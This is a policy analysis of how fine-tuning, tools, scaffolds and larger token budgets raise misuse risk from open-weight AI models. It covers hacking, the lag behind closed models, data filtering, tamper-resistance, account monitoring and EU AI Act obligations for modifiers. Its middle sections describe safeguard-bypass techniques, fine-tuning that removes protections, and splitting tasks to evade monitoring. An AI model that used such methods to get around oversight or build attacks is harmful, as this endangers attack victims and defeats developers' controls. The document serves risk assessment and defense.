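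People who make images can also see at once whether a picture looks right, and a failed attempt wastes almost no time or money. Someone with a hundred laboratory plans has no comparably quick way to tell which one works.

Abusive images are also easier to count than most other misuse. Victims recognise themselves, hotlines keep records, and uploaders often name a model after the person it depicts. Code written by a modified language model looks much like any other code, and someone who uses it to break into a system has no reason to reveal where it came from. Image models may therefore have more recorded harm than language models partly because the harm they do is easier to see.

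## Which modifications are the most worrying?

The most worrying modification at present is giving an open-weight model with strong hacking skills both tools that let it act on live systems and a scaffold that anyone can copy. For sexual imagery, fine-tuned weights matter more, because one small file can be enough to make a model produce it. Misuse in biology and chemistry could do the most harm, but the evidence that modification brings anyone closer to causing that harm is the weakest.

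### Seven tests for comparing modifications

This ranking uses seven criteria. The first is the size of the capability gain, which counts only in domains where misuse could do serious harm, so forty extra points in creative writing hardly matter. The cost and skill required determine how many people can make a modification, and ease of copying determines how many can use it afterwards. The ranking also considers whether the original developer can notice what is happening and whether anyone can withdraw the modification once it has spread. A small probability of harm matters more when the possible harm is more severe. The last criterion is whether software can check that an attempt has worked, because a user can then get reliable results from an unreliable model by retrying.

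| Test | Fine-tuned weights | Specialist tools | Scaffolds | Longer running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in a dangerous domain | From almost nothing to over 40 points in hacking; small in biology | Large where a tool supplies missing data, calculation or access | Usually a few points over another good scaffold; probably far more over none | Large in hacking; small where the agent gets no feedback |
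| Cost and skill | Tens of dollars to millions; needs good training material | Low for an existing tool, high for a new one | Free to download, but skilled work to design | Only money, often under $100 a run |
| Ease of copying | Very easy for small add-on files | Easy for software, hard for equipment or private data | Very easy | Nothing to copy; each user pays again |
| Visibility to the original developer | Only if the developer runs the training or the model | Requests and results, if the developer runs the model | The same, but tasks split into parts can look harmless | Token use, if the developer runs the model |
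| Reversibility | None once others have copies | Possible if one company hosts the tool | None for the code, but a closed developer can cut off the model | Ends with the account or the money |
| Severity of possible harm | Depends on the domain | Highest when the tool acts on live or physical systems | Higher, because one person can attack many victims | Higher, because an attack can go deeper |
| Automatic checking | Essential for reward-based training, useful for choosing examples | Tools often supply the check | A scaffold can build the check in | Much of the gain depends on it |

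Whether the original developer can see and reverse a modification depends more on the model than on the modification. If the weights are public, the developer cannot see modifications in any of the four columns or cut off anyone's access.

Longer running time makes the other three modifications more effective, even though it looks like the mildest of the four because nobody can pass it on. It is also getting cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the price of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

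### One expert's work in many hands

How easily a modification can be copied deserves more weight than it usually gets. If only one in a thousand people who would misuse a model could build a good hacking scaffold, publishing one would add nothing to what the best attacker can do, but up to a thousand times as many of these people would have one.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) divides potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on whatever they can download. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have computing power and private data comparable to those of the model's original developer. The paper considers the links between the groups more important than any one group, because a professional team can strip a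 model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to run. A team that has raised a model's capabilities can share its work in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes underground marketplaces that already sell ready-made AI attack tools to people with little skill.

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) explains why cheaper fine-tuning should produce more attackers. It considers small groups that want to carry out a chemical attack but find it too costly. Cheaper fine-tuning would give them better guidance, so some of them would find the attack worthwhile. It would also help the states that try to stop them, but the paper argues that the net effect would favour the attackers. The paper acknowledges that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for such an attack.

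They also treated risk as the product of the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. If the hazard doubles while vulnerability falls by two-thirds, the risk falls by a third. More dangerous models therefore need not cause more harm if defences improve fast enough.

Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This barrier may not last long. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the most capable models of the day within a year or less.

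### Live systems, combinations and unintended gains

Hacking comes above biology in the ranking, although a biological attack could kill far more people. One reason is that a model with a stolen password and a command line can act without relying on a person who may be clumsy, lose their nerve or get caught, and many copies can act at once. To do the same in biology, a model would need laboratory equipment, which is expensive, hard to copy and still needs someone to set it up.

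Modifications that fix different weaknesses can add much more together than separately. Imagine an attack with three stages, each of which a model completes 10% of the time, and three modifications that each raise one stage to 90%:

$$0.1^3 = 0.1\% \qquad 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.9\% \qquad 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 8.1\% \qquad 0.9^3 = 72.9\%$$

Testing the modifications one at a time would show that each adds less than one percentage point to the attack's success rate, but all three together turn an attack that almost never works into one that usually does. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining methods, which is reasonable when the methods fix the same weakness, such as poor reasoning, but not when each removes a separate obstacle. The espionage group that used Claude Code relied on a combination of this second kind, though nobody has measured what each part contributed.

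Combining modifications can also undo a precaution. Tse and colleagues point out that if developers filter hazardous texts out of a model's training data, the model can still use those texts when a retrieval tool supplies them. Modifiers can also merge separately trained models. Chan and colleagues cite work that merged a model trained in one language with another trained for a particular task, and the merged model did the task in that language. They consider it highly speculative that expert-level skills could be merged this way.

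Williams and colleagues note that a legitimate improvement can raise risk if people can also use it to cause harm. For example, a model that a company trains to find flaws in its own software can also find flaws in other people's. A memory feature that keeps an agent on track during office work will also help an agent that is breaking into a computer system. Improvements like these may spread furthest, because honest users have good reason to share them and little reason to test them for misuse.

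### Where published rankings disagree

Researchers have ranked the modifications differently, partly because they compared different things. The Princeton team ranked prompt rewriting first, but only among five cheap methods and for targets that could be reset, while Anthropic's study of banned accounts pointed to the scaffold. UK AISI also found that scaffolds mattered a great deal for programming in late 2024, when the best external ones raised success rates by almost 40% compared with a minimal one. That difference has since shrunk. Williams and colleagues emphasize the starting point more, since modification may be riskier when the original model is highly capable or its weights are public.

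A sharper disagreement is over whether the strongest model or the least controlled one is more dangerous. Tse and colleagues would match precautions to a model's distance from the closed frontier. An open-weight model that exceeded the frontier would get the most intensive testing, and one well below it would need only light measures. Saxe (2026), in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, gives nearly the opposite ranking. Saxe argues that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single difficult task, so criminals could gain more from private agents that help with many ordinary ones. The recorded attacks fit this view fairly well, since weak passwords and stolen keys caused more of the damage than sophisticated new exploits. But those attacks happened before criminals had much time to use open-weight models that can build such exploits.

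The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about hacking. It reports strong evidence that criminals and states use AI, but considers it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Its evidence on hacking predates most of the 2026 cases. It warns more firmly that open-weight models are easier to modify for harm and harder to monitor, and adds that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

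### How much risk do open-weight models add?

Recent debate has centred on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which had initially offered its own model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only to trusted defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws before criminals had a comparable model. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders.

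The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's defense of open release, which is that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools, not just the partners of a few developers of closed models. Z.ai also gave vetted security partners access before it published the weights. Both companies have a commercial interest in their position.

Sceptics question how much an open-weight model adds to existing risk. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with an acceleration in incidents rather than a leap. At the time, GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little public sign of disaster. A run of serious software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument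 but admitted being nervous about it and said that "fine" might understate the burden of adapting. Lambert still stresses that finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. One Firefox attack, for instance, works only if the victim visits a web page prepared by the attacker.

A quiet month or two is good evidence against immediate catastrophe but weak evidence against a moderate rise in ordinary crime, because intruders rarely reveal which model they used. A wave of disclosed flaws doesn't prove that harm is rising, since disclosure is also how flaws get fixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk from open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

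The risk an open-weight model adds depends on how well the controls on closed models work. The best closed models are more capable, so an open-weight model mainly adds uses that closed developers would have refused or detected. If attackers can easily deceive a closed model or use stolen keys, an equivalent open-weight model adds little. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against safeguarded Claude models. But UK AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, though the effort required differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. As closed models' safeguards improve, the marginal risk of an equally capable open-weight model rises, even if that model has not changed.

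Any such comparison should use the open-weight model at its most dangerous. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the model by what a well-resourced actor could make it do through fine-tuning, and regularly reviewing the cumulative trend.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026) calculated it from a general index of ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score, and the best closed model scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

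Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI has its own general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) used Epoch AI's separate index for hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched GLM-5.2 to earlier closed models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favour of open models, compared the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, eight with questions that are not public.

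| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | July | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
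| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 3 months |

The longer lag on private tests may mean that public tests overstate the capabilities of open-weight models, perhaps because similar questions got into their training data. The gap also widens on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at building exploits and could not complete the most difficult levels. All these estimates exclude models that closed developers have not released.

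It is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag in hacking had stayed roughly the same. Even if the lag stays constant, more dangerous abilities come within reach as the frontier advances. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches a closed model from June on three simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones.

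A shorter lag makes modification more dangerous because the modifier has less ground to make up. If the length of hacking task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, a lag of *m* months corresponds to this difference in task length:

$$\text{ratio} = 2^{m/4.7}$$

A ten-month lag gives a ratio of about 4.4, and a four-month lag gives only 1.8. In AISI's tests, a token budget 20 times larger extended task length six- or sevenfold, so an open-weight model with a large budget could plausibly match the best closed models on a small one. This calculation is rough, because the newest closed models have beaten the trend and their users can pay for longer runs too. AISI did not specially tune the open-weight models it tested, and it thinks its results slightly understate what they can do.

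A shorter lag also leaves defenders less time. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Writing a fix is only part of that work, because users remain exposed until they receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 access to security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks for six recent versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

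## Can the original developer foresee or prevent a dangerous modification?

A developer can foresee many dangerous modifications by trying them before release, but has to guess how much the methods will improve. Leaving dangerous material out of training can make some knowledge slow and expensive to restore, though it has done much less to limit hacking skills. After release, a developer can watch for misuse and block users only if it runs the model on its own computers.

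### Testing what a model could become

Testing a model as released shows what an ordinary user would get from it, but to find out what a modifier could get, evaluators have to modify the model themselves. They improve the prompts, add tools, try several scaffolds, allow longer runs and fine-tune the model on relevant work, and then judge it by its best results. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends this approach. It also advises evaluators to account for any gap between their own time and money and what an attacker might have when they interpret the scores.

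OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open-weight model should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. OpenAI ran this kind of test when it carried out a fine-tuning attack on its own gpt-oss models.

Even a thorough test goes out of date as people invent better scaffolds and collect better training data. Developers can allow for this with a safety margin, which is a gap between the level of risk they measure and the level they are willing to accept. Suppose a developer will not release a model without stronger safeguards if it could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. In the developer's best tests, the model manages tasks of 6 hours. The developer expects that, over the next year, larger token budgets will double this length, and that better scaffolds and fine-tuning will each multiply it by 1.5:

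$$6 \times 2 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = 27 \text{ hours}$$

The model passes, as would any model that tested below about 8.9 hours (40/4.5). But if larger budgets multiply the length by 4 instead of 2, the forecast rises to 54 hours and the model fails. A factor of 4 is quite possible if the developer tested with small budgets, since AISI found a six- or sevenfold effect from budgets 20 times larger. The calculation also assumes that the three improvements neither overlap nor reinforce each other.

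The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends larger margins for risks that are more severe or less certain. The size of the margin should also depend on how long it has to last. A developer that hosts its model can test it again in six months and tighten the safeguards, so the margin only has to cover six months of progress. For an open-weight model, the margin has to last until other models make it irrelevant to attackers.

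### METR's experiments with GPT-4

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made an early attempt to measure how large a margin should be. In 2024 it reported how versions of GPT-4 performed on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing faulty servers and answering research questions. The raw pre-trained model completed 5% of them. OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30%, an improvement about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts and tools and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at every step, raising the score to 38%.

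The last two scores each had a margin of error of 6 points, so the extra 8 points could be due to chance. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points:

$$8 \pm \sqrt{6^2 + 6^2} \approx 8 \pm 8.5$$

METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders cannot easily make dramatic improvements to a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent. The hacking results for gpt-oss fit this pattern. However, METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's service, and it did not choose the tasks to represent dangerous work. It also stopped every run at 500,000 tokens. Those agents had stopped improving by then, but newer ones can benefit from far more. The Feyospace team later raised one model's hacking score by over 41 points, so a margin based on METR's result would have been much too small for that model.

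### How developers' policies treat later improvements

OpenAI noted in its first Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests for severe risks, that fine-tuning or tailored prompts may bring out more of a model's abilities. It revised the policy in April 2025. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound. This is the right way to read such a test, but a lower bound does not show how much higher the true figure might be, so the developer still has to choose a margin.

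Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the revision for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall to see the policy updated (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI still ran such tests on gpt-oss four months later, but the revision left the company freer to decide when to test.

Anthropic's rule for releasing models used to include a margin. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous threshold, and otherwise had to add stronger ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a substantial rewrite of the policy in February 2026 and notes that such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect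 in July and provides for Risk Reports with external review, so outside reviewers could, in principle, challenge a margin that looks too small.

Developers have also begun to apply stronger safeguards before a test clearly shows danger. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes three examples from developers' model reports. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro within the next few months could reach a critical level. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

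The same thing happened with hacking in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model not yet released. This caution works best for closed models, because the extra safeguards stay in place. The developer of an open-weight model would have to delay the release, cancel it or make the model less capable.

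### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Data filtering removes texts on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from them and a modifier has less to build on. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. The stricter version discarded the rest. For the last stage of training, a milder version had a small language model check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

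The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but about as well in other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, so an innocent modifier is unlikely to bring it back.

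However, 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They consider good training data a greater obstacle. Another team had spent over $200,000 building the dataset they used, along with related material and tests, and genuinely hazardous data would probably be harder to obtain. The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how well filtering would work in a leading model that can carry out long projects.

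The experiment also confirmed Tse and colleagues' point that a model can still use filtered material when a search tool supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer along with each question, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

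This weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage can also read it without a model. The model adds more if the passage is hard to understand or the task requires combining many passages. The weakness can be useful to the developer of a closed model, who can leave sensitive knowledge out of the weights and supply it only to trusted users.

Partial removal worked less well for OpenAI. Besides filtering out hazardous biosecurity text, the company cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests, so the cut had no substantial effect. Half of a large collection probably still covers most of the same facts. Wallace and colleagues also found the result somewhat reassuring,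 because it may mean that an attacker could not quickly improve gpt-oss by restoring the missing biology data.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking is hard to filter out because it relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep.

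### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 as an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

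To measure the effect of the removals, Moonshot also trained a version without them. It tested whether models could build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. The scores come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
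| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the extra training would have raised the score 57.2 points above Kimi K3's, and the removals reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The coding tasks that Moonshot kept probably taught much of what an attack requires, such as understanding unfamiliar programs and correcting mistakes. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, so the extra training could build on whatever K3 had already learned about security.

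AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, the model met that standard because DeepSeek's open-weight model scored higher. But the standard is relative, so it allows open-weight models to become more dangerous as long as other models reach the same capability first. Someone modifying the model could also try to train the removed skills back in. The Feyospace team had already collected over 130,000 records of security tasks, so suitable material exists, and 81% is better treated as a lower bound on what the model could achieve.

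### Making weights resist fine-tuning

Some researchers try to make the finished weights hard to retrain. One method, called circuit breaking, changes how the model processes text on a dangerous subject so that its internal activity no longer carries usable information about that subject. Another simulates attacks during training by disturbing the model's internal activity in ways that bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely anyway. So far, a modest amount of further training has consistently undone these protections. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because training at the end of development tends to cover up knowledge without erasing it.

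### Control after release

A developer that keeps the weights private has more ways to intervene. Each method catches only some modifications, and each burdens legitimate users.

| Control | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on fine-tuning services | Training on the developer's own machines | Training of open-weight models elsewhere; tools and scaffolds | Fewer specialised models |
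| Screening of training data | Openly harmful examples | Harmless-looking examples that teach a dangerous skill | Less privacy; wrongly rejected medical or security data |
| Identity checks | Unknown or unsuitable customers who want sensitive features | Stolen accounts; qualified people with bad intentions | Delays, and exclusion of people without credentials |
| Account monitoring | Tools, scaffolds and long runs that show up in requests | Work split among accounts or models; anything run privately | Less privacy; wrongful suspensions |
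| Action by hosts | Models and add-ons that people share publicly | Private copies and disguised names | Loss of some legitimate research models |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider when to offer fine-tuning at all, because customers could train a model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often. Closing a fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing, prevents this but sends some customers to open-weight models, where at best another company can see what they do. If a customer trains one of Moonshot's Kimi models on Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, Thinking Machines could inspect the data but Moonshot could not.

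Screening the training data can miss a dangerous modification, because harmless examples can still add harmful abilities, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found. Testing every customer's fine-tuned model for dangerous skills would be a more direct check, but a good test can cost more than the fine-tuning.

**Identity checks** help a developer decide who may use sensitive features, such as hacking assistance with fewer restrictions. They can stop an anonymous novice, but not a trained scientist who has turned to harmful work or someone using a stolen access key. They also make access harder for students, independent researchers and small organisations, who may have good reasons for their requests but no one to vouch for them.

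**Account monitoring.** This is the only one of the five controls that can reveal a private scaffold, because the scaffold has to send its requests to the developer's model. It is how Anthropic found the espionage group that used Claude Code. The main difficulty is that attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and a monitoring system flags 90% of attackers but also 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people:

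$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

Automatic suspension would therefore cut off about eleven innocent customers for every attacker it stopped. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests having cheap software scan all traffic first, then having people review what it flags. This reduces wrongful suspensions, but it means employees may read some customers' private work.

A website that distributes models can ban harmful ones and search for copies. The Civitai case showed that these measures make harmful models harder to find but don't eliminate them. Hosts also have to judge a model's purpose from its name and description, so they may remove legitimate security or biology models.

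Licences can place conditions on those who download a model. TechInformed reports that the licence for Kimi K3 permits modification but requires some businesses offering the model as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot some influence over large hosts. An organisation that modifies the model for internal use needs no such agreement, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

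The developer of an open-weight model can temporarily have the other controls by first offering the model only through its own service. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. When Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is long enough to notice an obvious problem, but not to learn what skilled modifiers could turn the model into over several months.

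## Which regulations apply to those who modify or deploy a model?

Most people who modify a foundation model have none of the legal duties that apply to its original developer. In the European Union, a modifier takes on those duties only after a very large amount of further training, and the American state laws on advanced AI cover only a few large companies. Other EU rules depend on what the finished product is for and can apply to a small firm or a deployer that has done no training.

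### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI models and for the AI systems that people build with them. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional.

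In the medical note-taking example, Meta is the provider of the Llama model. The software company that fine-tunes Llama and sells the result as a note-taking product is the provider of an AI system, and the hospital is the system's deployer. The software company's obligations depend mainly on whether it has also become the provider of a new model.

Providers of general-purpose AI models (roughly the Act's term for foundation models) must document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation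 duties unless the model has systemic risk.

The EU can now enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

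### The one-third test

The Act does not specify how much change turns a modifier into the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses the computation spent on training:

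$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the original training took 6×10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2×10²⁴. A fine-tuning run of 10²² operations, which would be large for a small company, is only 0.5% of that.

The fine-tuning that improves hacking skills can be far smaller still. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the version with 8 billion parameters took about 1.7×10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or about 5.8×10²³. Cyber-Zero fine-tuned this model on at most 620 million tokens, which took about 3×10¹⁹ operations. That is about 1/19,000 of the threshold, but it raised the model's score on practice hacking exercises by almost ten points.

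OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 further on a third as many tokens as the original run had used. An outside company that did the same would have reached the threshold exactly, but the test requires exceeding it.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original developer used, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For the model in the first example, this would lower the threshold sixtyfold, from 2×10²⁴ to about 3.3×10²². A run of 10²³ operations would then count as a major modification only because the original developer had kept its figures private.

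The European Commission chose a relative limit because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computation with a larger model, so a single fixed limit would have treated modifiers of large models more strictly. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently reach the limit and said it was mainly intended for the future.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and test and reduce that risk.

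The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no revised version as of May 2026. Mayer Brown's later legal update, *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same basic threshold for general-purpose models.

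### What a computation test misses

Tools, retrieval systems, written instructions and scaffolds use no training computation, so they count as zero under this test, however much they increase a model's capabilities. A change of scaffold more than doubled one gpt-oss model's score on patient histories, and larger token budgets made longer hacking tasks possible, but neither would bring a modifier closer to the threshold.

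The counting rules also leave out some of the computation behind fine-tuning. A modifier who trains a model on a stronger model's answers does not have to count the computation used to train the stronger model or, if the answers are publicly available, the computation used to generate them.

The European Commission could in principle still treat a modifier with a small training run as a provider, because computation is only an indicator of significant change. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, also treats significant change as the core test and one third of the original computation as a rule of thumb. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than this share. A company reading this would reasonably conclude that its scaffold or small fine-tune is exempt.

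The main argument for counting computation is that a modifier can calculate the figure before starting, without running any dangerous tests, and an official can check it. Measuring capabilities would be more accurate, but somebody would have to test each modified model in every dangerous field, and results can vary greatly with the scaffold and token budget. The European Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for capability and has left open the possibility of using benchmarks to decide which models count as general-purpose.

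The Act still partly covers modifications below the threshold. Duties move to a major modifier partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a change will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can be expected to consider smaller changes. Its duty to assess systemic risk lasts as long as the model does. That duty achieves less for an open-weight model, because the provider may foresee a dangerous scaffold but cannot stop people from using it.

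The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may also help decide whether the customer or the original provider made the modification when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. A company can become a model's provider without modifying the model. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there takes on the model provider's duties.

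### When a modifier or deployer becomes responsible for a high-risk system

The Act's rules for a system depend on its purpose. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, grading students, some police work and the safety components of certain products. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to supervise it.

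Under Article 25, a deployer or other outsider becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, meaning that it makes a change the provider had not planned for and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

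None of these requires training the model. Suppose the hospital adapts its note-taking product to rank emergency patients by urgency. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it had only rewritten the instructions and connected a patient database. The software company would no longer be the provider of that version. It would still have to give the hospital the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

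Vague marketing can have the same effect. According to Mayer Brown, under draft guidance from May 2026, a provider that presents a system as broadly useful and does not exclude high-risk uses will be treated as having intended them. A small company that sells a general office agent may therefore want its instructions and sales material to exclude uses such as ranking job applicants.

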